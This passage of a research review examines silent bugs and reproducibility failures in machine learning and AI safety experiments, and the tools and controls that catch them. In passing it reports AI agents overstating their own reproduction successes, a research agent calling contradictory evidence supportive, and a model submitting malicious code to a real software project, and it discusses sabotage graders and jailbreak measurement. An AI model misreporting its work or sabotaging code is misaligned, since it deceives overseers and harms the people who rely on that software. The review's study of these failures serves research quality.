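Any estimate has to start from machine learning research in general. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) searched the code of papers that apply machine learning to other sciences. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had people rerun the main experiments of papers that the ICML conference had selected as Spotlights. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to read published AI papers, and *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected complaints from people who had tried to use a paper's code. The audit closest to alignment is *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), which covers mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain a model's behavior from its internal computations.

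| Material | What counted as an error | Who confirmed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of 17 science papers | Any of 66 coding faults | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | At least one in 12 papers (71%) |
| 1,463 results from 36 ICML papers | Published number outside the range expected from five reruns | Five people working separately | 183 results (12.5%) |
| Text of 2,500 AI papers | Objective mistakes in formulas, tables or text | Human reviewers, for a sample of 316 | At least one in 99.2% of papers |
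| 7,553 complaints about 1,149 papers | Anything that hindered reproduction | The users who complained, with an AI filter | 52–59% concerned a wrong set-up that caused no crash |
| 30 interpretability projects | Failing any item on a checklist | An AI agent, compared with one human expert per project | Over 90% had a reproducibility failure |

Samsonau's 71% is not the share of papers with wrong results. One program, for example, took a random seed from the user but never used it, which makes a run impossible to repeat exactly but need not change its conclusion. In an earlier sample of 32 papers, only 5 of the 85 confirmed faults were in the critical category, which includes letting test data leak into training. Those five faults affected at most 16% of the papers. The tool rated another 52 faults as high and 28 as medium, but those categories include problems such as slow loops and small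 random differences between GPU runs, which need not make a conclusion wrong. The fault counts could be too high or too low. Sonnet accepted only 40 of the 74 faults that the tool flagged in the 17 papers, and no human checked its verdicts. On a separate set of notebooks labeled by people, the tool found every case of one kind of leakage but missed every case of another.

In the ICML audit, 15% of the results that people managed to rerun did not match the published figure. Wang and colleagues judged matches by a range that should contain 95% of faithful repetitions, so chance alone could explain up to a third of the mismatches. But they sampled only highly rated papers with usable code, which may be more reliable than most.

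A separate, AI-assisted comparison found 238 contradictions between what these papers describe and what their code does, affecting 669 results. One paper gives a learning rate of 0.0001 where its code uses 0.001, but the mistake could be in the paper, and the experiment could have used the right value. Wang and colleagues warn that people have not validated these findings and that nobody has measured how the contradictions affect the scores.

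A bug in published code may not have affected the published result. For one paper, the released program gave all 10,000 images in a validation set the same label without reporting an error, and running it produced a loss of 8.90. With the correct labels, the loss was 2.29, close to the paper's 2.30, so the paper's experiment evidently did not have this bug.

Bianchi and colleagues' checker examines the text of papers rather than their code, so it would miss almost every fault described in the earlier sections. More than half of the mistakes it found were in mathematics. It flagged a potentially substantive mistake in 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of papers in the journal TMLR. This category includes anything that could seriously confuse a reader, such as overstating the size of a dataset a hundredfold. Reviewers confirmed 83% of the sampled mistakes. The checker found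 only 60% of the errors that Bianchi and colleagues planted in their own papers, so the true number of mistakes may be higher.

The complaints in *ReproRepo* can't give an error rate for papers, because Li and colleagues kept only papers with at least one complaint. The conferences they started with had accepted 12,686 papers, but that total can't serve as the denominator either, since a paper without complaints may have had no users. An AI agent inspected three projects without complaints and listed 18 possible problems, and Li and colleagues found good evidence for 14. The "wrong set-up" category is also broad and includes missing files. Programs that run to the end but give a number different from the paper's belong to another category, which agents found harder to detect without running the code.

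In the interpretability audit, AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects and people produced the other 10. A project failed an item if the evaluating agent failed it in any of three runs, and the checklist even penalized needlessly repeated code. Some failures, however, affected results. One research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72. The human experts missed this problem. The evaluating agent found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts noted, plus 51 that they missed.

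The underlying libraries have similar problems. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, classified 308 fixed bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI. Wrong output without a crash was one of the three most common symptoms, along with crashes and failed installations. In one such bug, Colossal-AI kept loading the same prompts instead of new ones. Like Jahan and colleagues' 22% figure for silent faults, these results cover only reported bugs.

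### Why the percentages can't be averaged

The audits count different things, such as papers with one mislabeled equation, results that five people could not reproduce, and complaints about a missing file, so they do not measure the same error rate.

The highest percentages also depend on how many things the auditors looked for. If each of 66 independent checks had a 2% chance of finding a fault in a given paper, 74% of papers would have at least one. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, looked for nine kinds of problem in the design and reporting of 101 studies, and only one study had none. An earlier audit in the same field, by some of the same researchers, found demonstrable errors in 22 of 49 papers, or 45%. The later audit also counted missing details, so its higher rate does not necessarily mean the field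 got worse.

Failing to reproduce a result does not prove there is a bug either. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce published results. The best agent overall succeeded on 41% of papers that had released their code, data and trained models, 27% of those without trained models, and 12% of those without code. Missing materials could account for much of that decline. In the ICML audit, agents given the original code reproduced an average of 76% of the results that people had already reproduced. With repaired code, a working software environment and a written guide, they reproduced 93%, so most of their original failures had nothing to do with whether the finding was true.

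The figures closest to a rate of serious bugs are the 16% upper limit for critical faults in Samsonau's earlier sample and the 15% of rerun ICML results that did not match. Both include some false alarms and harmless errors, and leave out bugs that recur when the same code is rerun. A rate between a few percent and 20% seems plausible for ordinary machine learning experiments, but this is a guess from indirect evidence. The rate could be quite different for safety research, which often uses newer test software and models that outsiders can't run.

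### Why striking results are more likely to be wrong

Even if few experiments have a serious bug, many of those with striking results might. Suppose 100 of 1,000 experiments have a serious bug. A bug can produce a large effect where none exists, so suppose also that 30% of these experiments give a striking result, compared with 5% of the other 900. That makes 30 striking results with bugs and 45 without, so 40% of the striking results come from experiments with a serious bug.

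More generally, if a share $b$ of experiments have a serious bug and a bug multiplies the chance of a striking result by $r$, then the share of striking results with a bug is

$$\frac{br}{br + 1 - b}.$$

The answer depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Experiments with a serious bug | Bug halves the chance of a striking result | No effect | Doubles it | Multiplies it by six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
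| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 5% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 24% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 20% | 11% | 20% | 33% | 60% |

None of the audits measured $r$, which probably differs for each kind of fault. Noise from a serving engine can create a surprising difference between two models or hide a real one. These shares also count all results with a bug, not all of which are false, because some experiments would have given the same striking result without the bug.

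Researchers can make the problem worse by debugging disappointing results more thoroughly than welcome ones. For example, a team might start with 100 bugs, half of which favor its hypothesis and half of which work against it. The team investigates disappointing results and finds 80% of the bugs behind them, but it accepts most welcome results and finds only 20% of the bugs behind those. Of the 50 bugs that remain, 40 favor the hypothesis, even though nobody was dishonest.

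The earlier cases fit this pattern. Hugging Face's engineers found the bug in SmolLM3 because the new model was doing worse than its smaller predecessor. The teams whose mixed-policy methods beat a faulty baseline had no poor result to prompt an investigation. OpenAI looked for flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified among the problems its model had failed, which is a sensible way to find tests that reject correct answers but a poor way to find tests that accept wrong ones.

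A known answer can have a similar influence. One research agent that Bai and colleagues examined was repeating a well-known interpretability experiment, in which it had to find the parts of a model that perform a task. Those parts alone should preserve most of the model's performance, but the ones the agent found preserved −4.2%. The agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the explanation. Bai and colleagues suspect that it may have remembered the published conclusion from its training data.

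In safety research, the result people hope for depends on who they are. A company about to release a model would like to see a low rate of dangerous behavior, while a researcher hoping to publish a warning would prefer a high one. Selective debugging could therefore make models look safer in some reports and more dangerous in others, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### When several labs make the same mistake

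Independent replication would normally catch many of these bugs. Suppose a second team tries to reproduce all 75 striking results from the example with its own code. If it exposes 27 of the 30 results with bugs and confirms all the sound ones, only 3 of the remaining 48 results, or 6%, have a bug. But if the bugs are in a library that both teams use, the second team reproduces all 75 results, including the 30 with bugs, and the share with bugs stays at 40%.

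In chemistry, *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2026) found evaluation problems in at least 18 of the 26 papers that reported scores on MassSpecGym in the benchmark's first year. MassSpecGym tests models that identify an unknown molecule from its mass spectrum, which chemists can obtain by breaking the molecule into fragments and measuring their masses.

Several of these papers reused MIST, a model that predicts a molecule's structural features from its spectrum so that a second model can generate the molecule's structure. MIST's developers had validated it on one spectrum at a time. Other teams processed spectra in batches, which required padding the shorter ones. The attention mask should have excluded this padding, but it added 1 to the padding's attention scores instead. Because the model exponentiates the scores to get weights, this multiplied the padding's weight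 relative to the real data by $e$, or about 2.7, so the padding received more attention than it would have without any mask.

One trained copy of MIST, which several later systems reused, had another problem. Liu and colleagues combined it with a second model called MolForge and measured how often the first answer was the right molecule:

| Version of MIST | Spectra processed together | Correct first answers |
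|---|---|---|
| Reused copy | 24 | 31.75% |
| Reused copy | 1 | 10.73% |
| Newly trained, with corrected mask | Not specified | 3.29% |

The masking bug alone does not explain the inflated score. The pattern suggests that test data had leaked into the reused copy, but Liu and colleagues could not reproduce the inflation by following the documented training procedure. The best system on their corrected leaderboard scores 9.05%, so a team that inherited the old copy could have appeared far ahead of the field without improving anything.

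Everyone who used the benchmark inherited a defect in one of its tasks, in which a model has to pick the right molecule from a list. The right answers had kept the text formatting of their source databases, while the wrong ones all had one standard format. A classifier that never saw a spectrum picked the right molecule 99.66% of the time by looking for the nonstandard format. When all the candidates had the same format, it scored 8.20%. Teams also inherited different scoring settings, and Liu and colleagues found that changing these could reorder the leaderboard even when the models' answers stayed the same.

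A similar fault affected a safety leaderboard for models that control robots. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) describes an evaluator error that added a false safety penalty for a fall only when the robot completed its task, which made more capable models look more dangerous. A second lab running the same evaluator would have reproduced the misleading result.

### Which safety findings are most exposed

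A small fault can reverse a small difference between two models or methods. In their *SafetyRepro* experiments, Li and colleagues found that the choice of evaluation package moved one model's score on the bias test BBQ by 22.7 points. Readers who see only "BBQ" in two papers may not know that the papers used different packages. The same problem affects comparisons of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) quotes Chouldechova and colleagues' conclusion that "measurement choices, not attack quality, often drive the reported differences" in success rates.

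Any finding that depends on a single harness is subject to all of that harness's faults, however many models or runs it covers. Testing ten models with the same broken grader tests the grader only once. Outsiders often can't try another harness, because the company that claims its model is safe may be the only one with access to the model, the test and the transcripts. The *NeurIPS* position paper argues that the most consequential claims therefore tend to be the least reproducible.

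Findings about rare behaviors are vulnerable because the grader's error rate can easily exceed the behavior's rate. Suppose a model sabotages its task in 0.1% of runs, and the grader wrongly flags another 0.5%. The measured rate is 0.6%, and five of every six flagged runs are false alarms. A modest change in the false alarm rate would then look like a large change in the model's behavior. Someone can read all the flagged transcripts and remove the false alarms, as Kadadekar did with refusals that seemed to depend on the batch. Finding the cases the grader missed is much harder, because they are among thousands of apparently normal runs.

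Null results may be the most vulnerable to these faults, because a broken test and a well-behaved model both produce a zero. If a dangerous behavior never appears in 3,000 independent runs, a standard calculation puts its rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But if a harness fault keeps the model from encountering the opportunity for that behavior in nine runs out of ten, only 300 runs are useful, and the limit rises to about 1%. If the fault affects every run, the zero provides no information about the rate. As Navaie points out, safety claims are usually claims of absence, so this situation is common in safety research.

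*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reimplemented published attacks and examined the six that fell furthest short of their reported success rates, by 16.2 points on average. A more careful implementation improved five of the six and reduced the average shortfall to 7.6 points. Small errors in the prompt wording or retry rules could make an attack much weaker. A developer who tested a model with the first version would have overestimated its resistance. The remaining shortfall could come from further errors, changes in the models or inflated original reports.

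Findings are safest when a fault in the test setup could not easily have produced them. One authentic transcript can be enough to show that a model is capable of some behavior. UK AISI's records of Claude Mythos 5 submitting malicious code to a real software project establish that it did so, whatever was wrong with the test. They are much weaker evidence of why it did so or how often it would do so elsewhere.

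Ordinary noise does not overturn large effects, but a large bug can, as the reused copy of MIST shows. Large effects are much more convincing when separate teams find them using independently written code, different models and different graders. A comparison is also more robust if the likely faults would bias the results against its conclusion. For example, if a harness sometimes stops a model before it can finish a dangerous task, a high success rate is still good evidence that the model is dangerous, but a low rate is poor evidence that it is safe.

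## Checks that catch silent bugs

Researchers can look for these faults before an odd result appears. The most direct check is to compare the program's output with that of a reference implementation, a simple, slow and trusted version of the same computation. Two correct programs can disagree in the last digits, so the hard part is deciding how large a difference counts as an error.

### One training step against a trusted copy

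Wen and colleagues at Amazon describe Plumbline, a system that divides a training run into parts and compares each part with a reference that the code under test did not produce. In September and October 2026, Plumbline checked 13 combinations of five open-weight models and three training frameworks.

Its step check trains the first few layers of a released model for one step. A CPU then repeats the step in FP32 with the model's official code, one document at a time. This avoids the fast kernels, the packing of documents and the division of work among chips, where many faults occur. For each group of layers, such as attention or the experts, the check computes the relative error

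$$s = \frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert},$$

where $g$ is the framework's gradient, $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference gradient and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a list of numbers. If the reference gradient is (3, 4) and the framework computes (3, 4.5), the error is 0.5/5, or 10%.

To see how much of the error is harmless, Wen and colleagues measure the relative difference between two identical runs of the framework, and between the reference's BF16 and FP32 gradients. A layer group fails if its error exceeds four times the larger of these two noise floors. With floors of 0.5% and 1%, the limit would be 4%. They repeat the comparison with one setting changed at a time, because a layer can be correct under the standard settings and wrong under others.

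The limit of four leaves little room on either side. Steps with no known defect had errors of up to 3.44 times the larger floor, and the defective steps that failed had errors of at least 4.35 times. The 4.35 figure includes only defects that the check caught, so a subtler defect could have passed.

Other parts of a run have exactly one correct result, so checking them requires no tolerance. To test how the framework saves a model, Plumbline trains it for one step with a learning rate of 0. The learning rate multiplies every update, so the weights can't change and the exported file must match the original bit for bit. Any difference comes from loading, converting or saving the model. Plumbline also fills every parameter with NaN before loading a model, which reveals any parameter that the loading code skips. To check the training data, it compares every token and loss mask entry with those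 from the model's official chat template.

Plumbline found 61 problems, 32 of them silent:

| What went wrong | Problems | Silent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss masks differed from the official release | 12 | 11 | The loss mask for GLM-5.3-Flash left out the token that ends a reply |
| Layers failed when split across chips, packed or run with other kernels | 14 | 6 | Some DeepSeek-V4-Flash weights received eight times their correct gradient |
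| Training failed at particular text lengths | 9 | 1 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ran out of memory on long documents |
| The optimizer lost or misapplied updates | 7 | 4 | In BF16, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed did not |
| A resumed run differed from the saved one | 5 | 5 | The loss of GLM-5.3-Flash was off by up to 3.7% after resuming |
| Conversion altered the model | 10 | 5 | The 32 experts of gpt-oss-20b each had a matrix with its rows and columns swapped |
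| Jobs on several machines hung or failed to start | 4 | 0 | Every GPU was busy, but the first step never finished |

Comparisons with a reference first revealed 29 of the 32 silent problems, while full training runs first revealed only one. At least 16 silent problems were in runs that had passed Plumbline's test for stable training. The run with the swapped matrices started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it passed because the loss fell steadily and the test did not check how high it was.

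The total of 61 counts a mistake separately for each framework it affects, so the number of distinct mistakes may be smaller. Plumbline also needs a trusted reference to check a layer, so it did not check the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had no suitable reference code. If a framework uses the official code, both sides of the comparison contain the same bugs. Checking a single step can also miss faults that develop slowly, such as the FlashAttention-3 error that destabilized a run after 25 billion tokens.

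### Comparing runs across many chips

Training on many chips adds another source of faults, because the program has to split the model and recombine the results. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), now called nnTrace, runs one training step on a single chip and again on several, then compares the results of every layer.

They estimate the harmless error by running the single-chip version twice, the second time with its inputs changed by about one BF16 rounding error. If the model is numerically stable, that change grows only slowly from layer to layer. In their tests, rounding produced relative errors of about one BF16 rounding step, while the bugs they plotted produced errors about 100 times larger.

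A fault in an early layer also changes the outputs of the layers after it. To locate the fault, TTrace feeds each layer the same artificial input in both versions, so only the faulty layer's output differs.

In NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and a related library, TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs its developers tested it on, plus three new ones. One bug selected the wrong word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) when the model was split across chips. TTrace detected it after one step, in 54 seconds, while a 3% difference in the loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to appear. Detecting all 11 known bugs doesn't show how many TTrace would miss among bugs that nobody has noticed.

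Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpGuard*, do without a tolerance. They fix the random seeds, the order of the data and the choice of kernels so that two correct runs should match bit for bit. Their system stores a short fingerprint of each layer's result and reports the first one that differs. (Batch-invariant kernels allow a similar exact comparison of a model's answers.)

ByteDance used OpGuard on a training run with about a thousand GPUs, in which a kernel occasionally corrupted a few rows of the embedding table. The fault was a race: the result depended on which of two operations finished first. The loss initially differed from that of a correct run by only 0.00001. Engineers had already spent five days switching settings and kernels without finding the cause. OpGuard has helped diagnose about 20 production faults, including a case in which two training frameworks applied different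 loss masks. It checks whether two runs match exactly, so it can't find a bug that both contain.

### Rules learned from healthy runs

Developers often have no second run to compare with. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced TrainCheck, which instead learns rules from small training programs that work correctly, such as official tutorials, and monitors new runs for violations.

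Such a rule can catch a bug that occurred in the training of BLOOM-176B, a large open model. The developers split most layers among 384 GPUs, but each GPU in a group kept its own copy of some small layers. A bug in the optimizer limited the size of the gradients for those layers on only one GPU, so the copies gradually drifted apart. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers noticed the problem after 10 days, while investigating another error. TrainCheck inferred from a run on two GPUs that such copies must stay equal. When the researchers reproduced the bug, it took effect in the second step and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

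TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 real silent errors within one step of the fault. Monitors that watched for unusual losses or accuracies caught 2. Of the two errors TrainCheck missed, one stopped training early because the program miscalculated the number of steps, and the other corrupted a saved model. The evidence for both was in ordinary program variables, which TrainCheck doesn't track. Its false positive rate was below 2% when it learned from five or six programs, and below 5% when it learned from two or three.

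TrainCheck saves space by recording hashes of the model's values rather than the values themselves. Its rules can therefore check whether two values are equal or whether one has changed, but not whether one is too large. It would probably miss errors like the wrongly averaged loss in fine-tuning, which changes every gradient without breaking an equality. A bug in the example programs could also become part of the rules.

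### Most silent bugs are outside the model

*torchtest2* is a much faster tool that runs 18 checks on a model and one batch of data in about a second. One check replaces an image in the batch and tests whether the results for the other images change. This check found a bug in GCViT, an image model in the popular timm library. The code arranged the information about each image in the order 1, 2, 1, 2 instead of 1, 1, 2, 2, so the prediction for one image depended on the others in its batch.

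*torchtest2* detected 78% of the bugs that its developer had injected into 191 models not used during its development. The commonly recommended check of whether a model can learn a single batch detected 22%.

A team that tests only its model code will miss most of the likely faults. Of 27 real silent bugs in two collections, only 6 were in places that a test of the model alone could examine, and the rest were in the surrounding code. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 88 silent errors for TrainCheck and attributed 32% to users' code and 32% to frameworks, with most of the rest in mathematical operations, hardware and compilers.

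### Controls on the experiment

A training program can pass all these checks and still produce a misleading result because the benchmark or grader is wrong. Researchers can detect this with controls, which are runs whose correct outcome they know in advance.

**Planting a fault** shows whether a check can fail. Plumbline does this whenever a tolerance might hide an error, and accepts a result only if the check catches the planted fault. The same method works for a safety grader, which should flag a transcript with an inserted act of sabotage. Inserting an admission of cheating into a model's reasoning tests whether a grader can see it. If a check catches all of $n$ planted faults, its true miss rate for faults of that kind is probably below about $3/n$. For the last-token test, which caught all 192 artificial attention leaks, that limit is about 1.6%. But people can plant only the faults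 they think of, which is why *torchtest2* did much better on injected bugs than on real ones.

Planting a harmless change is also useful. *torchtest2* added no-op code to 190 models and raised no new alarms, so it was not simply detecting that a model had been modified.

**Running an agent that does nothing** shows how many points a benchmark awards for no work. If the agent passes 12 of 100 tasks, perhaps because their tests already passed before it started, up to 12 points of every model's score are unearned. This check misses exploits that require action, such as tampering with the grader. An agent that does nothing also looks perfectly safe on a test of dangerous behavior, so such tests need evidence that the model could have acted.

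**A task with a known answer** tests whether the whole system can succeed. A correct solution to a benchmark task should get full marks, and if it doesn't, the task, the grader or the resource limits are at fault. The equivalent in training is to check that the model can memorize a small set of texts. Resolve AI, which trains models for its own products, reports that a memorization test helped it find two silent bugs after a model scored badly even though its loss had fallen normally. The test can't rule out an attention leak, because seeing later tokens would make memorizing easier.

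**Shuffling the labels** can rule out some leaks from the test into training. The researcher assigns the right answers at random before running the whole experiment, so there is nothing real to learn. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a system without leaks should then score about 50%, and a score above roughly 53% would be suspicious. Shuffling also destroys shortcuts in the data, so it can't detect problems like the unusual text formatting of the right answers in the chemistry benchmark. Hiding the questions while keeping the real answers exposes that kind of shortcut.

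**A properly tuned baseline** ensures that a new method doesn't win only because the baseline was badly trained. The method and the baseline need the same tuning effort, because keeping the best of many versions inflates a method's score. The team should also compare its baseline with one trained by independent code, since tuning can't fix a bug such as an optimizer that discards most of the gradient.

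**Reading transcripts** can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a model refusing a task it was marked as failing, copying an answer, or never receiving the question. It can't reveal a small shift in probabilities, and readers may not recognize a fault that produces normal-looking text.

### Three ways to repeat an experiment

How much a repeated experiment proves depends on what it shares with the original. Here, "another stack" means different training software with the same data and settings:

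| Fault in the original | Rerun the same code | Run on another stack | Reimplement from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lucky run | Exposed by enough repetitions | Exposed by enough repetitions | Exposed by enough repetitions |
| A defective chip | Exposed on other hardware | Exposed on other hardware | Exposed on other hardware |
| A bug in the training code or library | Survives | Usually exposed | Exposed unless the new code uses the same library |
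| A mistake in the data or settings | Survives | Survives | Exposed if the new team prepares its own |
| A faulty benchmark or grader | Survives | Survives | Survives unless the new team replaces it |

Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 168,574 medical questions and answers, both in PyTorch and in a framework they had written from scratch. Comparing the two exposed 17 faults, although five also caused an obvious failure. In the most harmful one, the new framework used a generic chat template instead of Qwen's own. Correcting this changed the loss by 0.15, whereas correcting two arithmetic errors changed it by 0.0003.

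After the repairs, the losses from the two frameworks differed by an average of 0.13% across 42 measurements. Tran and Dang used only one random seed, so they can't tell whether two runs of the same framework would differ by less. The faults they describe in detail were in the new framework and the programs that used it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an established stack can expose errors in a new one than that a new stack can expose errors in an established one.

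Running the second framework took about as long as running the first, not counting the work of writing it. As much quicker checks, Tran and Dang recommend comparing the untrained model's loss on both stacks, which takes minutes, and comparing the tokens that both produce for a few examples.

Programs written independently can still contain the same mistake. Tran and Dang cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In Tran and Dang's own study, four faults appeared only when they controlled the framework from additional programming languages, which handled memory or parallel work differently.

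### AI agents that repeat and audit research

Reimplementing a paper takes a person a long time, so AI agents could make this check far more common. *RECLAIM* gave four agents one attempt each at reproducing the main results of 100 NeurIPS papers, and even the best agent failed on most of them. None of the agents used a Claude, GPT or Gemini model, so the strongest current systems may do better.

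The agents often misjudged their own work. They claimed 128 successes in 400 runs, but an AI auditor that checked the logs and outputs credited them with only 73. It credited MiniMax-M2.7 with 10 successes when the agent had claimed 43, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 27 when it had claimed 19. The auditor's verdicts mostly matched those of human graders. In 63 runs, the agent wrote its own version of the method without testing any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their allowed computing time, so running out of time was rarely the problem.

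A successful reproduction may be only weak evidence that a paper has no hidden bugs. In 58 of the 73 confirmed cases, the agent ran the paper's own main program, so any bug in that program would also have been present in the reproduction. In another 76 runs, the agent carried out the experiment faithfully but got a result outside the accepted range. No human repeated those experiments, so the cause could be the agent, chance or an error in the paper.

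This costs an average of $66 per confirmed reproduction, which is cheap enough for routine use. Agents would be more useful for finding bugs if researchers asked them to write independent code and compare it with the original step by step.

AI models can also look for errors directly. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, November 2026) tested an AI auditor on programs, reported results and data. Some tests also included fixed checks, ordinary programs that apply set rules, such as tracing each reported number to its source.

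| Material | Checker | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short general programs | AI, eight readings | 30% | 16% |
| Scientific code, with the whole problem as the task | AI, eight readings | 88% | 69% |
| The same code, with one step as the task | AI, eight readings | 73% | 36% |
| Results that contradict their records | Fixed checks | 49 of 49 | 0 of 74 |
| False results entered consistently in every record | Fixed checks | 0 of 25 | 0 of 74 |
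| False results entered consistently in every record | AI, four readings | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 |
| Data tables with planted errors | Fixed checks | 66% | 0% |
| Data tables with planted errors | AI, four readings | 46% | 3% |

The false alarms matter a great deal when bugs are uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 short programs are faulty. At the rates in the first row, the auditor would flag 30 faulty programs and 144 sound ones. Only 17% of the flagged programs would be faulty, so a person would have to examine nearly six to find each faulty one. The auditor would miss the other 70 faulty programs.

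The 30% figure is low partly because every faulty program had already passed the visible tests, and many of the missed faults involved behavior that the instructions did not clearly specify. The programs were only a few lines long, so these rates may not apply to a large training library.

Fixed checks and AI auditors catch different faults. A fixed check can trace thousands of numbers to their sources without a mistake, but it will pass a false number that was copied consistently into every file. The AI auditor often caught such numbers by working out the result from the code. However, it missed every duplicated row and shuffled column in the data tables, which a program can detect easily. Together, the two methods caught 80% of the faulty tables.

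The items meant to be sound also needed checking. Dong read the AI's 12 apparent false alarms on reported results and found that 8 were correct reports of defects Dong had introduced by accident.

### Which checks would have caught the known faults

Most of the documented faults had a check that would have taken little effort compared with the damage they did. The checks and effort estimates in this table are inferences from how each fault works, except for BLOOM-176B and gpt-oss-20b, where researchers ran the listed check. Hindsight also makes these checks look like less work than they are, because a team has to run many checks without knowing which fault it has.

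| Fault | Check that would have caught it | Cost | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2022 scaling-law fit stopped too early | Fit artificial data with a known answer | Minutes | Another team repeated the fit |
| Two halves of SmolLM3's layers started with correlated values | Compare the starting values | Seconds | An older, smaller model was doing better after about a trillion tokens |
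| DeepSpeed's optimizer ignored most of each batch | Recompute one update from the whole batch | One training step | Another team compared the baseline with a different library |
| Claude dropped its most probable token | Compare fast and exact token selection in the production system at many batch sizes | A little serving time | Users complained, and engineers investigated |
| FlashAttention-3 gave wrong gradients late in training | Recompute gradients in FP32 on data from the run, at intervals | A few slow steps | The gradient grew a thousandfold |
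| Copies of BLOOM-176B's layers drifted apart | Check at each step that the copies are equal | One small comparison per step | Developers were investigating another error |
| gpt-oss-20b loaded with swapped rows and columns | Compare one step with the reference | One step on a few layers | An AI agent read the conversion code |
| A safety test deleted its questions | Read a few of the longest prompts as the model receives them | Minutes | Researchers reviewed the code after the first experiment |
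| SWE-bench repositories contained the fixes | Read successful transcripts, then rerun without access to the fixes | Hours of reading and a second run | Users saw agents reading later commits |
| A hacking test counted refusals as failures | Read a sample of failed transcripts | Hours | UK AISI analyzed 6,390 transcripts |
| OpenAI's graders saw the model's reasoning | Put a unique string in the reasoning and search the grader's input for it | One test per environment | OpenAI scanned its past training runs |
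| A chemistry model paid attention to padding | Compare one spectrum processed alone and in a batch | Seconds | Another team examined papers that used the benchmark |
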